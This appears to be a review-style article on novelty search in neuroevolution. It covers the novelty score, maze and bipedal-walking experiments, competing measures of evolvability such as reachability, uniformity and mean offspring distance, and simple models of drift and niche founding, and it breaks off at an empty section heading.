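# Novelty search and evolvability: does selecting for new behaviour make policies better at producing more of it?

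## Novelty search, reward-driven search and evolvability

Novelty search is an evolutionary method for finding policies, the rules by which a robot or a game-playing program turns what it senses into what it does. Most methods of this kind keep the policies that earn the most reward. Novelty search keeps the policies that behave least like anything the search has already produced, regardless of reward. The method dates from 2008, when Lehman and Stanley, two computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, reported in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* that a search with no information about the goal of a maze reached that goal far more often than a search that rewarded getting closer to it. Proponents also claim that novelty search improves evolvability, meaning that populations bred for novelty become better at producing new behaviour when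 they mutate. The early evidence bears only on the claim about reaching goals.

### Evolving a policy

A policy takes in what the agent senses at a given moment and outputs an action. In work on novelty search, the policy is usually an artificial neural network. For example, Lehman and Stanley's maze robot feeds ten sensor readings into its network: six distances to nearby walls and four signals that roughly indicate the goal's direction. The network's two outputs turn the robot and push it forward. What the robot does depends on the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. The list of weights is the policy's genome.

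*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a single policy acts in its task from start to finish (one episode) and collects reward. The outer, evolutionary loop begins with a population of policies, usually random. In each generation, it copies the policies with small random changes to their genomes (mutation), runs every copy through the inner loop, and then chooses which genomes will have offspring (selection). Some algorithms also mix the genomes of two parents.

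This procedure needs no gradients, which standard reinforcement learning uses to calculate which way to move each weight to raise the reward. Lorenc (2025) points out in *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* that, without them, evolution must play out whole episodes to get a single number per policy, so it learns less from each episode. Evaluating policies on many computers at the same time partly makes up for this.

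Lehman and Stanley built their searches on NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that evolves the wiring of a network along with its weights. NEAT starts with small networks and lets them grow. In the 2008 maze runs, each offspring had a 10% chance of gaining a connection and a 0.5% chance of gaining a unit. The population held 250 policies, which the algorithm replaced one at a time. A run lasted 250,000 evaluations, equivalent to 1,000 generations.

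### The novelty score

Reward-driven search and novelty search can use the same population, the same mutations and the same selection rule. Both go through these steps:

1. Run each policy in the task for a fixed time.
2. Give each policy a score.
3. Let the policies with the highest scores reproduce, and drop those with the lowest.
4. Mutate the offspring and return to step 1.

Only the second step differs. In reward-driven search, the score is the reward, which the evolutionary literature calls fitness. For a maze robot, a sensible reward is a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out, which Lehman and Stanley used.

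Novelty search needs some preparation before it can score anything. The experimenter has to say what counts as behaviour, and write a function that boils an episode down to a few numbers. For the maze robot the function returns just two, the x and y coordinates of the spot where the robot stops. Those numbers place the policy at a point in behaviour space, and the novelty score measures how empty the neighbourhood of that point is:

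ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

The score is the mean distance between policy x and its k nearest neighbours in behaviour space, μ₁ to μₖ, where dist is the distance between two behaviours. The neighbours come from a reference set made up of the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. For example, a robot that stops where dozens in this set have stopped scores close to zero.

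Lehman and Stanley set the number of neighbours, k, to 15 and remarked that moderate changes made little difference, but gave no figures. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), Gomes, Mariano and Christensen ran novelty search 30 times on each of six mazes with values of k from 1 to 199. With every kind of archive they used, a k of 15 gave either the best success rate or one statistically indistinguishable from the best.

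The archive records where the search has been. Without one, a population could leave a region, lose every policy that had been there, and later receive high novelty scores for returning. The 2008 rule was to store a behaviour if its novelty score exceeded a threshold, which was adjusted to keep additions slow and steady. The threshold fell by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed with no addition and rose by 20% if more than four behaviours were added in that period. Any evaluated policy also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score.

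These details may not matter much, at least in mazes. When Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, capped the archive at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search still solved their hardest maze in all 40 runs and took about as long as it did without the cap. Gomes and colleagues found that an archive of randomly chosen policies worked better than an archive of the most novel ones, and that using no archive, with k = 5, did not do significantly worse than their best settings.

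The formula measures distance between behaviours, not genomes. Two very different genomes may send a robot to the same corner, while a tiny mutation may send it somewhere else. Gomes and colleagues found that novelty search covered behaviour space less evenly as they raised the mutation rate, with a correlation between mutation rate and evenness of −0.96 under NEAT and −0.88 under a simpler algorithm. They hypothesise that a low mutation rate lets a population refine the behaviours it has, while the changing target of novelty keeps it from settling down.

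### A worked example

Robot A stops at (1,1), B at (1,2), C at (2,1) and D at (6,1). The goal is at (2,3), the archive is empty and k = 2. D then has two offspring, E and F, which stop at (6,2) and (7,1).

| Robot | Stops at | Distance to goal | Novelty among the first four | Novelty after D's offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,1) | 2.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | (1,2) | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| C | (2,1) | 2.00 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
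| D | (6,1) | 4.47 | 4.50 | 1.00 |
| E | (6,2) | 4.12 | – | 1.21 |
| F | (7,1) | 5.39 | – | 1.21 |

Reward-driven search picks B, which is closest to the goal, and ranks D last. Novelty search picks D. Its two nearest neighbours are C, 4 units away, and A, 5 units away, so its score is (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5, and none of the others scores above 1.21.

Once E and F exist, each lies exactly one unit from D, so D's score falls to (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which ties it with A for last place. D itself has not changed, but its corner of the maze has filled up. The next robot to earn a high score will be one that stops away from both clusters. At (4,5), for example, it would get 3.92. A robot that stopped exactly on the goal would get 1.71, with no bonus for reaching the goal. That beats all six robots in the table, but only because none of them has stopped quite there.

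The archive matters if D's whole family later dies out. If the archive is empty, a newcomer at (6,1) would again score 4.5. If it holds D's behaviour, the newcomer's nearest neighbours are the stored D, at distance 0, and C, at distance 4, so the newcomer scores 2.

The example uses straight-line distance, as the 2008 paper does, while the 2011 paper uses squared distance. Squaring the distances raises D's score from 4.5 to 20.5, and D still ranks first. In other cases squaring could change the ranking, because it gives extra weight to farther neighbours.

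### Deception and the hard maze

Picking D to reach (2,3) makes sense, even though it looks perverse, if the walls leave only a route through the right-hand side of the map. In that case, B is in a dead end.

A reward signal is deceptive when following it leads away from the policies with the highest reward. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the fingers pull apart. Escaping requires first pushing the fingers further in, which a reward for pulling them apart would penalise. They call the intermediate steps that a solution depends on stepping stones, and object that these often go unrewarded.

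The experiment used two mazes, both with dead ends that point towards the goal. In the medium maze, a robot can score better than it would in the dead end by going part of the way along a harder, weaving path. In the hard maze, the correct route first leads much farther from the goal than the dead ends are, so a policy that starts along it scores worse than one that has driven into a wall near the goal. Each robot had 400 time steps, and a run succeeded if any robot stopped within five units of the goal. Each method had 40 runs per maze. The control was NEAT with selection based on random scores.

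On the medium maze, novelty search and reward-driven search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and reward-driven search needed 56,334. The lottery succeeded in 21 runs out of 40. On the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, reward-driven search in 3 and the lottery in 4. (A later passage in the 2011 paper gives 4 for reward-driven search.) Distance to the goal was therefore no better a guide than chance there. The comparison between novelty search and reward-driven search is reasonably fair, because both ran on the same algorithm with the same settings and both scores depended only on where the robot stopped.

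The maze result is often cited to two papers, from 2008 and 2011, but both report the same experiment. The maze means and standard deviations in Lehman and Stanley (2011) match those in the 2008 paper to the last digit. According to the 2011 paper, the roboticist Jean-Baptiste Mouret independently reproduced the maze results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm, which lacked NEAT's mechanisms for keeping genomes diverse.

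Lehman and Stanley argue that the task itself keeps a search for novelty from wandering for ever, even though there are endlessly many ways to be different. A walled maze has only so many places where a robot can stop, and huge numbers of genomes lead to each of them. Once a population has used up the easy ways of hitting a wall, it can score well for novelty only by avoiding walls, and a robot that avoids walls can navigate.

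They tested this reply by removing two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could keep doing new things by driving off into open space, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 runs out of 100 and reward-driven search in 2, which is not a significant difference. So novelty search's 39 successes in 40 runs on the original maze depended a good deal on the enclosure.

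### The walking robot

Mazes favour novelty search because they consist largely of dead ends. Lehman and Stanley's second experiment instead used a simulated two-legged robot in a three-dimensional physics engine. The robot controlled six joint movements (two at each hip and one at each knee), and its only two sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. It had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could, and an evaluation ended early if it fell. Walking is also deceptive, because early robots all fall over and the reward favours those that fall farthest from the starting point. A robot that has started to swing its legs rhythmically, which is the beginning of a real gait, may fall sooner and score lower.

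The reward was the square of the distance covered. Novelty search measured behaviour as the position of the robot's centre of mass, sampled once a second, so two robots could reach the same spot by different gaits and still count as different. Over 50 runs of each method, the best walkers covered 4.04 metres on average with novelty search and 2.88 metres with reward-driven search. The best gait overall covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with reward-driven search. Only three of the 50 reward-driven runs produced a gait that passed four metres.

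Novelty search had a real advantage here, but a smaller one than in the maze. Its results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04 under reward, so some of its runs must have gone badly. About 80% of its runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the reward-driven runs settled on a few lurching steps.

These two experiments are the historical case for novelty search. Lehman and Stanley warn against taking them to mean that novelty is the better method in general, partly because novelty search exerts no pressure to improve a solution once it has found one. Later tests suggest combining novelty with reward. On their six mazes, Gomes and colleagues got the most successes by scoring policies on both, either with equal weights or as two separate objectives, and both versions beat novelty alone.

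### Novelty of a policy and novelty of a state

Some reinforcement learning methods resemble novelty search because they also reward the unfamiliar. They give an agent an exploration bonus, which is extra reward during training whenever it enters a state that it has seldom or never visited. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list several ways of judging how unfamiliar a state is, such as estimating how often the agent has been there or checking how badly a model predicts what happens next. These methods all score each state separately. Novelty search scores a policy only after the episode ends, by comparing a single description of everything the policy did with the descriptions of other policies.

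A maze robot that tours every corridor and then returns to its starting point would collect many exploration bonuses on its first tour, but novelty search with final position as the behaviour would score it the same as a robot that never moved. Conversely, a robot can cross only well-explored corridors, stop one turn beyond the last known stopping place, and get a high novelty score with almost no bonus.

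A bonus usually shapes one agent, whose weights change as it learns. Conti and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a cross-shaped maze in which each arm demands its own skill, such as swimming or climbing. A single agent has to learn all four skills in turn, and neural networks tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones, so it may end training skilled only in the arm it learned last. A population can keep different agents for different skills, such as one that swims and another that climbs.

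*Deep Curiosity Search* (Stanton and Clune, 2018) classes both methods as across-training novelty, because both compare current behaviour with the whole history of training. Under either method, a place visited early permanently loses its novelty value, even if it turns out to matter later, as when the agent explores a corridor that ends in a locked door before it finds the key. The paper's own method rewards the agent for reaching new locations within a single game and clears the record of visited locations when the next game starts.

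Novelty search determines which genomes have offspring, so over many generations it can shape how mutation affects them. An exploration bonus in an ordinary learning agent cannot affect evolvability in this way because the agent has no offspring.

### What can count as new

Novelty search depends on the function that maps each episode to a point in behaviour space, because differences that the function leaves out have no effect on selection. For example, a robot that finds a second route to a familiar corner gets credit for it if the function records the whole path, but not if it records only the final position. Recording the whole path also gives credit for pointless wriggling on the way to the corner.

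Lehman and Stanley varied the definition of behaviour on the hard maze and found that novelty search worked well under most of the changes. Sampling the robot's position up to 200 times per episode, which makes a behaviour space of 400 dimensions, caused no significant loss. They also laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots in the same square as identical. Only the coarsest grids hurt performance, and the worst, with 16 squares, took about three times as many evaluations as the original definition. Using the reward itself as the behaviour, so that all robots at the same distance from the goal counted as identical, did serious damage, and novelty search then solved the maze in 11 runs out of 40. The 16-square grid does less harm because it groups robots that are near each other, while distance from the goal groups a robot in a dead end with one on the far side of a wall that may be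 well along the right path.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, tried to specify which differences between genomes the behaviour function can ignore. Their criterion is how likely a genome is to have a descendant with a given reward after some number of generations of mutation. Genomes with the same likelihoods can safely be treated as the same behaviour, since exploring from both would be redundant, but those with different likelihoods should be kept distinct.

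The researchers tested the idea on a square grid of 10,000 positions, where they could calculate each position's prospects. The best genome was in one corner, and the grid was symmetrical about the diagonal running to that corner, so each position had the same prospects as its mirror image. Treating mirror images as one behaviour reduced the average number of evaluations needed to find the best genome from 63,440 to 27,427. Folding the grid along the other diagonal shrank the behaviour space by the same amount but treated positions near the target as identical to positions far from it, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

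Real tasks do not come with this information. As Kistemaker and Whiteson concede, anyone who could calculate the prospects of every genome would already know the best one, so in practice the experimenter guesses which description of behaviour to use. It is hard to foresee when a guess will be wrong. Final position worked better than eight positions sampled along the way in the medium maze, and made no difference in the hard maze. It was much worse in a third maze with many narrow corridors, and they could only speculate as to why. They conclude that a method designed to do without reward still depends on prior knowledge about what affects reward. That seems right, and it limits what any result about novelty can mean, because behaviour is always new with respect to a description that somebody chose.

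### Evolvability

Evolvability is the capacity of a policy, or of a whole population, to produce varied new behaviour through mutation. For example, two robots that both stop at (6,1) have the same novelty score. But if a hundred mutated copies of the first all stop within a step or two of (6,1), while a hundred mutated copies of the second stop all over the maze, the second robot is more evolvable. Measures of evolvability include the share of behaviour space that the offspring reach. The claim under test is that, over many generations, selecting for novelty should leave a population whose offspring are more varied than those of policies selected for reward. The maze and walking results cannot settle this, because they measure how often a search reached the goal and how far its best robot walked, not how varied the offspring of the resulting policies are.

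## How evolvability is measured

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, use a toy problem that shows how two policies with the same behaviour can differ in evolvability. A genome has two genes, x₁ and x₂, and its behaviour is a single number:

φ(x₁, x₂) = −5 sin(2πx₁ / (11 − 1.8x₂))

Both genes range from −5 to 5, and x₂ controls how fast the behaviour swings as x₁ changes. The genomes (0, 5) and (0, −5) both have behaviour 0, but a mutation that adds 0.5 to x₁ moves the first to −5, the edge of the behaviour space, and the second only to −0.78.

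To find such differences in a real policy, an experimenter has to mutate it many times, run the offspring, and choose a measure that summarises what they did. Different measures can rank the same two parents in opposite orders.

Evolvability has several definitions, so the term alone does not determine how to measure it. *Early usage and meaning of evolvability* (Crother and Murray, 2019) traces the word to the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson, who used it in 1931 to mean the ability to evolve. Biologists have since used it to mean the ability to generate variation or the variation a population already contains, among other things. *On the Critical Role of Divergent Selection in Evolvability* (Lehman, Wilder and Stanley, 2016) sorts most of the definitions into two groups, those about the ability to meet a particular adaptive challenge and those about creative potential, meaning the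 variety of behaviours within reach. Many tests of novelty search measure variety.

### Counting behaviours and cells

The simplest measure of variety is a count of distinct behaviours. In *Evolvability Search*, Mengistu, Lehman and Clune (2016) generate 200 offspring from a parent and go through them one by one, adding an offspring's behaviour to a list only if its distance from every behaviour already there exceeds a threshold of 0.01. The parent's evolvability is the length of the final list.

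That threshold is very small. In their maze, distance means the squared distance between final positions, so if they measure positions in the maze's own units, two robots count as different when they stop more than a tenth of a unit apart. A parent could get the top score of 200 with offspring that all stop inside a circle two units across, in a maze 200 units wide. Offspring lower the score when they do practically the same thing, such as hitting the same wall at the same spot.

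A coarser method is to lay a grid over behaviour space and count cells. Doncieux and colleagues define reachability as the share of cells that at least one offspring reaches:

R = (cells reached) / (all cells)

One way to measure evolvability in a maze is to divide the final positions into 50 × 50 = 2,500 cells, sample 5,000 offspring per parent, and compute R, the fraction of cells that at least one offspring reaches. If a new task required ending in a cell picked at random, R would be the chance that one of the sampled offspring already did.

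The maximum possible R depends on the grid and the number of offspring sampled. Walls put some cells out of reach, so the maximum is usually below 1. A sample of 200 offspring can reach at most 200 of the 2,500 cells, which caps R at 0.08. Reachability figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same grid and the same number of offspring.

### Evenness and distance

Two parents can reach the same number of cells and still differ in how often they reach them. Doncieux and colleagues therefore add a second measure, uniformity, which compares the offspring's distribution p with a perfectly even distribution q over the same cells:

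U = 1 − JSD(p, q)

JSD(p, q) = √(½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)), where m = ½(p + q)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance. D(p‖m) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ), which is zero when p and m match and grows as they differ more.

For example, suppose a behaviour space has ten cells in a row, numbered 1 to 10, and two parents have 20 offspring each. Parent P has five offspring in each of cells 1 to 4. Parent Q has 13 in cell 1 and one in each of cells 2 to 8. P's offspring occupy four cells, so R = 0.4, and they are spread evenly over those cells, so U = 1. Q's offspring occupy eight cells, so R = 0.8.

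Q's distribution p is 0.65 in cell 1 and 0.05 in each of the seven others. The even distribution q is 0.125 in all eight cells, so the midpoint m is 0.3875 in cell 1 and 0.0875 elsewhere. With natural logarithms, the divergences of p and q from m are 0.140 and 0.171. Their mean is 0.156, and its square root is 0.39, so Q's uniformity U is about 0.61. Doncieux and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm. In base 2, Q's uniformity would be 0.53 and P's would still be 1.

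P is therefore the better parent by uniformity and Q by reachability. Uniformity alone can be very misleading. A parent whose 20 offspring all land in one cell also gets a perfect 1, because offspring in a single cell count as evenly spread. Doncieux and colleagues exclude empty cells so that uniformity does not partly repeat what reachability measures. Gomes and colleagues, whose version of the measure they adapted, included them. Counting all ten cells gives Q a uniformity of 0.54 and P 0.48, which reverses their order.

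Gašperov and Đurasević (2023), in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*, use distances instead of a grid. Their basic definition of evolvability is the largest distance between any two offspring. Because a single freak offspring can set that figure, they also define a sturdier version, the mean distance over all pairs:

η* = (1 / (m(m − 1))) Σ |φ(θ′) − φ(θ″)|

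Here m is the number of sampled offspring, φ(θ′) and φ(θ″) are the behaviours of two different offspring, and the sum covers every ordered pair.

| Measure | P | Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 0.4 | 0.8 | Q |
| Uniformity over reached cells | 1 | 0.61 | P |
| Uniformity over all ten cells | 0.48 | 0.54 | Q |
| Largest distance between offspring, in cells | 3 | 7 | Q |
| Mean distance between offspring, in cells | 1.32 | 2.21 | Q |

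Mean distance reflects how far apart the occupied cells are, which the grid measures do not. If P's offspring occupied cells 1, 4, 7 and 10 instead of cells 1 to 4, its reachability and uniformity would not change, but its mean distance would rise to 3.95, well above Q's. However, mean distance can be high even when offspring reach few cells. A parent with ten offspring in cell 1 and ten in cell 10 would reach only two cells but have a mean distance of 4.74, the highest so far.

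Small samples make these measures noisy. Suppose Q's 20 offspring reflect its true odds, 65% for cell 1 and 5% for each of the other seven. Another 20 offspring would then reach about 5.5 cells on average, not 8. Getting the average close to 8 would take about 100 offspring.

Evolvability is separate from the distance between parent and offspring, which Gašperov and Đurasević call local sensitivity. A robot that stops in one corner of a maze may have offspring that all stop in the opposite corner. Its sensitivity is high but its evolvability is low, because the offspring are all alike. Gašperov and Đurasević call such policies "dissimila". They suspect that these policies trap novelty search much as a dead end traps reward-driven search, because the offspring look new at first but don't lead to further new behaviour.

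### One parent or a whole population

All of these figures describe individual evolvability, the variety that comes from one parent. Many studies report the population's average or its highest value. Lehman and colleagues object that a population of copies of one very evolvable policy would maximise both.

One example is a pair of two-legged robots, one that hops on one leg and one that walks. Mutating the hopper mostly produces variations on hopping, and mutating the walker mostly produces variations on walking. If the two are equally evolvable, a measure of individual evolvability gives no reason to keep both, even though the pair can lead to far more gaits than either alone.

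Population evolvability reflects this difference. Doncieux and colleagues compute it by pooling the sampled offspring of every member and calculating R and U for the pool. In the ten-cell example, three copies of Q have an average individual reachability of 0.8, and their population reachability is also 0.8 because they all cover the same eight cells. Three parents like P, covering cells 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 7 to 10, have an average individual reachability of only 0.4, but together they reach every cell, so their population reachability is 1.

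Gašperov and Đurasević also define a population version of the measure, as the mean distance between all members of the next generation. It takes less computation, because the search has to produce the next generation anyway, but it uses far fewer offspring per parent.

Lehman and colleagues think population evolvability is the better goal, since no single policy could plausibly lead to every behaviour. They point out that nearly all studies up to 2016 had measured individual evolvability. A finding that novelty search raises one kind of evolvability does not show that it raises the other.

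### Adaptability and reward

Adaptability belongs to the other family of definitions. The experimenter changes the task, such as by using a different maze or damaging a robot's motor, then continues evolution from the evolved policies and records how readily they solve the new version. Shorten and Nitschke (2016), in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Evolutionary Robotics*, define evolvability in this way, as a population's responsiveness to environmental change.

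Adaptability to a new task is closer to what most people want from evolvability, but the result depends on which task the experimenter picks. Doncieux and colleagues note that an easy new task may require no adaptation, while a hard one may be beyond every population in the study. In either case, the test finds no difference between populations. The result also depends on how the further evolution is set up, including its population size and selection rule, so adaptability is not purely a property of the policies.

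Mengistu and colleagues use a test that falls between the two families. They take a parent evolved in one maze, place 200 of its offspring in a maze more than twice as wide, and record what share of a 450 × 450 grid the offspring visit. The test involves no further evolution, so it measures variety in an unfamiliar maze rather than adaptability in the full sense.

Other measures use the offspring's reward. *BONSAI* (2026) defines a parent's evolvability as the expected score of its mutated children, ε(s) = E[v(s′)], where v is the score and s′ is a child. The method evolves written documents called skills, not policies, and v is the share of held-out tasks that a document solves. The same reasoning applies to policies. Two parents with the same score may differ in evolvability because one sits on a plateau, where most small changes are harmless, and the other on a narrow peak. Gašperov and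 Đurasević also cite a definition by Ferigo and colleagues that uses the mean difference in reward between parents and offspring.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures a similar property of policies, called neighbourhood width. This is the amount of random noise that must be added to a policy's weights before half of the altered policies can no longer do the task, meaning that their rescaled reward is below 0.5.

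Measures of this kind can conflict with measures of variety. A policy whose offspring all do the same good thing has a very wide neighbourhood but the lowest possible reachability. The result also depends on where the reward is. If only cell 1 gives a point, the offspring of parent Q average 0.65 points and those of parent P average 0.25. If only cell 4 gives a point, the averages are 0.05 for Q and 0.25 for P.

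*Meta-Learning an Evolvable Developmental Encoding* (2024) optimises for evolvability using the QD-score, the sum of the best rewards found in each cell of behaviour space. A parent therefore scores well when its offspring are both varied and good. The drawback is that somebody has to specify a reward again.

### Useful and useless variety

The main objection to counting behaviours is that most of them may be worthless. Shorten and Nitschke give the example of a robot that hides in a corner. A parent that produces such a robot has more varied offspring, but the added variety is unlikely to help with any task. The biologists Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg defined evolvability more narrowly in 1996, as a genome's ability to produce adaptive variants. Later reviews tend to drop the word "adaptive". Both Crother and Murray and Lehman and colleagues list the 1996 paper among the definitions that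 concern variation.

The problem is worse for walking than for mazes. Under Mengistu and colleagues' measure, a parent whose offspring fell over in 200 different ways would get the maximum count, while a parent whose offspring all walked the same way would get a count of one. Mengistu and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that rewarding every kind of variation equally may work against useful constraints, such as one in the genome that keeps both legs the same length when leg length varies.

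Lehman and colleagues still defend the measure because it is easy to compute, has support among biologists and does not depend on a particular goal. They add that the alternative, adaptability, sets an unrealistic standard, since a policy with a perfect score would have to evolve quickly towards any goal. They argue that complex abilities in nature arose through opportunistic tinkering, not the pursuit of a target.

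Doncieux and colleagues give the most concrete defence of measuring variety. They argue that if nobody knows which behaviour a future task will need, the best preparation is to be able to reach as many behaviours as possible, with similar chances of reaching each. This is a good argument for R and U when the future task could plausibly lie anywhere in behaviour space, as with a goal placed somewhere in a maze, but a weak one for walking, where most of the possible behaviours are not useful. Variety is therefore best treated as a stand-in for adaptability, and its value can only be checked by experiments that set a new task in each domain.

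### Beyond the first generation

The measures of variety described so far are based only on a parent's immediate offspring. Gašperov and Đurasević call this "highly myopic". Suppose parent A's offspring are split evenly between cells 1 and 2, and parent B's between cells 3 and 4. The two parents have the same reachability and uniformity. But if policies in cells 1 and 2 only have offspring in those same cells, while policies in cells 3 and 4 often have offspring in cells 5 and 6, then B's descendants will cover four cells after two generations and A's will still cover two.

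Their remedy, l-evolvability, is the expected number of cells that a policy's descendants visit at least once within l generations, given a fixed total number of descendants, U (unrelated to uniformity). With l = 1 it reduces to the ordinary count of cells. Breeding all those generations would be expensive, so they propose an estimate based on a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current position:

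1. Divide behaviour space into cells.
2. Generate offspring from the policy and record their distribution over the cells.
3. Run a search such as MAP-Elites, which keeps the best policy found in each cell, and use its history to estimate the probability that a policy in cell i has a child in cell j.
4. Treat these probabilities as a Markov chain that starts from the distribution in step 2.
5. Simulate U random walks on the chain.
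6. Count the cells that the walks visit.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 several times and take the average.

Each simulated step saves running a real episode. The method can also identify "wormholes", cells whose policies often have offspring in remote parts of the space.

Its main limitation, as Gašperov and Đurasević acknowledge, is that step 3 requires a search that has already explored the whole space, so the estimate comes too late to guide that search. The number of grid cells is also hard to choose. With too few, nearly all children stay in their parent's cell, and with too many, the search never visits a large share of them.

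A further difficulty seems more serious. After the first generation, the chain gives every policy in a cell the same prospects, yet policies in the same cell can have very different offspring, as the genomes (0, 5) and (0, −5) do. The chain therefore captures which regions of behaviour space are good to be in, but averages away the differences between genomes within a region, which are what novelty search supposedly improves.

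BONSAI avoids this by estimating a document's evolvability as the mean score of all its descendants so far. This needs no extra evaluations, and the estimate becomes more accurate as the search produces more descendants, but it is unreliable for documents that have only a few.

### The choice of behaviour space and mutation

Every measure of variety depends on the choice of behaviour space, just as the novelty score does. Doncieux and colleagues illustrate the risk of a poor choice with a maze robot whose behaviour is defined as its final orientation instead of its final position. A robot that spins on the spot could have offspring facing in every direction, and so a reachability of 1, without exploring the maze. They therefore require the space to be "aligned" with the tasks the robot may face, which takes the same kind of prior knowledge as novelty search.

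The scores depend just as heavily on how mutation works. In the toy problem, a change of 0.5 in x₁ moves the genome with x₂ = 5 much farther than the genome with x₂ = −5. A change of 2 reverses the order, because it takes the x₂ = 5 genome through one full cycle and back to exactly 0, while the x₂ = −5 genome moves to −2.94.

Mutation operators differ considerably between studies. Gašperov and Đurasević draw mutations from a Cauchy distribution, which makes mostly small changes and occasionally very large ones. Doncieux and colleagues use an operator that keeps every weight between −5 and 5. The same policy could therefore get different evolvability scores from the two groups, even on the same task and grid.

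The scale of a network's weights causes a related problem. In a network that uses the common rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten does not change what the network does. Noise of a fixed size will still disturb the two versions differently, although they are the same policy. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* deals with this by scaling the noise to the size of the weights in each part of the network, and measures of variety could do the same.

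In the walking experiments by Mengistu and colleagues, each genome carries its own settings for how often and how strongly its connections mutate, so these settings evolve too. A policy's count of distinct behaviours can therefore rise either because its network is arranged so that small changes lead to different gaits or because it mutates more. The count alone is not enough to tell which happened.

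## Theory and abstract models

Novelty search scores a policy on its own behaviour, without sampling its offspring to measure how varied they are. If it raises evolvability, it must therefore do so indirectly, by letting evolvable lineages leave more descendants than others. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this should happen, some of which depend on selection for novelty and others only on the absence of a fixed goal. Most of the evidence comes from simulations so simple that evolvability is either a number in the genome or can be counted quickly.

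### Drift

Lehman and Stanley (2013), in *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, tried to explain, without appealing to pressure to adapt, why living things seem to have become more evolvable over time. Suppose that offspring inherit their parents' evolvability, that every lineage starts with the same form, and that chance decides which individuals reproduce. The lineages that change form most readily will move farthest from the starting form, and the least evolvable will stay near it. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a centrifuge, which separates particles by density.

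The first model has 40,000 organisms that reproduce at random for 3,000 generations. Each organism has a niche, which is a square on a two-dimensional grid, and an evolvability, which is the probability that its niche shifts by one square in a given generation. All organisms start in the central square with an evolvability of 0.05. Evolvability has a 1% chance per generation of changing by up to 0.005 in either direction.

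A lineage that stayed at 0.02 for the whole run would move about 60 times, and one that stayed at 0.08 about 240 times. The typical distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the two would end up roughly 8 and 15 squares from the centre.

Over 50 runs, the average evolvability of all organisms did not change significantly. The average rose only when Lehman and Stanley calculated it within each niche and then across niches. For example, suppose ten organisms start in one niche with an evolvability of 0.05. Later, eight are still there, at 0.045, and the other two each occupy a niche of their own, at 0.07. The mean over organisms is still 0.05, but the mean over the three niches is 0.062.

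Drift therefore doesn't make a population more evolvable, but it does mean that picking one policy from each region of behaviour space should yield more evolvable policies, on average, than picking at random from the population.

The model's definitions nearly guarantee this result, because Lehman and Stanley define evolvability as a rate of movement and then find that the fast movers get farthest. Their second model is a better test, because evolvability in it depends on what simulated robots do in a maze. Each robot has a tiny neural network with 18 possible connections, each of which is excitatory, inhibitory or absent. That allows 3¹⁸ genomes, or about 387 million (the paper gives 38.7 million). A robot's niche is the square where it stops on a 20 × 20 grid. Its evolvability is the number of different niches reached by the 36 genomes that differ from its own in one connection.

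Lehman and Stanley calculated the niche and evolvability of every genome in advance, so they could simulate two million robots evolving by drift for 250 generations by looking up these values. Evolvability again rose when averaged over niches and stayed flat when averaged over organisms. They also found that parents' evolvability correlated well with that of their offspring, which the whole argument depends on and the first model had assumed.

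### Founding new niches

Three further models add population growth, which produces a real increase in evolvability. In the simplest, a single organism starts in the central square of the grid, every organism has two offspring, and a niche holds at most five individuals. The simulation discards any offspring that arrive at a full niche. Survival within a niche is random, so no organism can outcompete another.

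In a full niche, five parents produce ten offspring for five places, so each parent leaves one survivor on average. An organism that enters an empty niche can leave two descendants, then four, and fill the niche by the third generation. Evolvable lineages enter empty niches more often, so they have this reproductive advantage more often. Average evolvability rose across the population, and it rose faster than the niche average had under drift alone.

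The same happened when Lehman and Stanley gave the small-network robots limited niches. From the 50th generation on, these robots were significantly more evolvable than the drifting ones, even though a single generation of the drifting population contained more robots than the limited-niche population produced in its whole run.

The last model used NEAT, which has too many possible genomes to list, so Lehman and Stanley estimated evolvability by counting the niches that a sample of mutated copies reached. (The methods section gives the sample as 200 copies, but a figure caption gives 300.) In 50 runs of 50,000 evaluations each, they compared niches based on where robots stopped with niches assigned at random. From 2,500 evaluations on, evolvability was significantly higher with the behavioural niches.

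This control makes the NEAT model the most useful of the five for policy search. Both versions had limited niches, so crowding alone cannot explain the difference, and the niches had to correspond to behaviour for evolvability to rise as it did. However, none of the models is novelty search, because they have no novelty score or archive, and occupied niches stay occupied. Novelty search instead keeps its population at a fixed size and drops policies from crowded regions.

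### Full niches and extinctions

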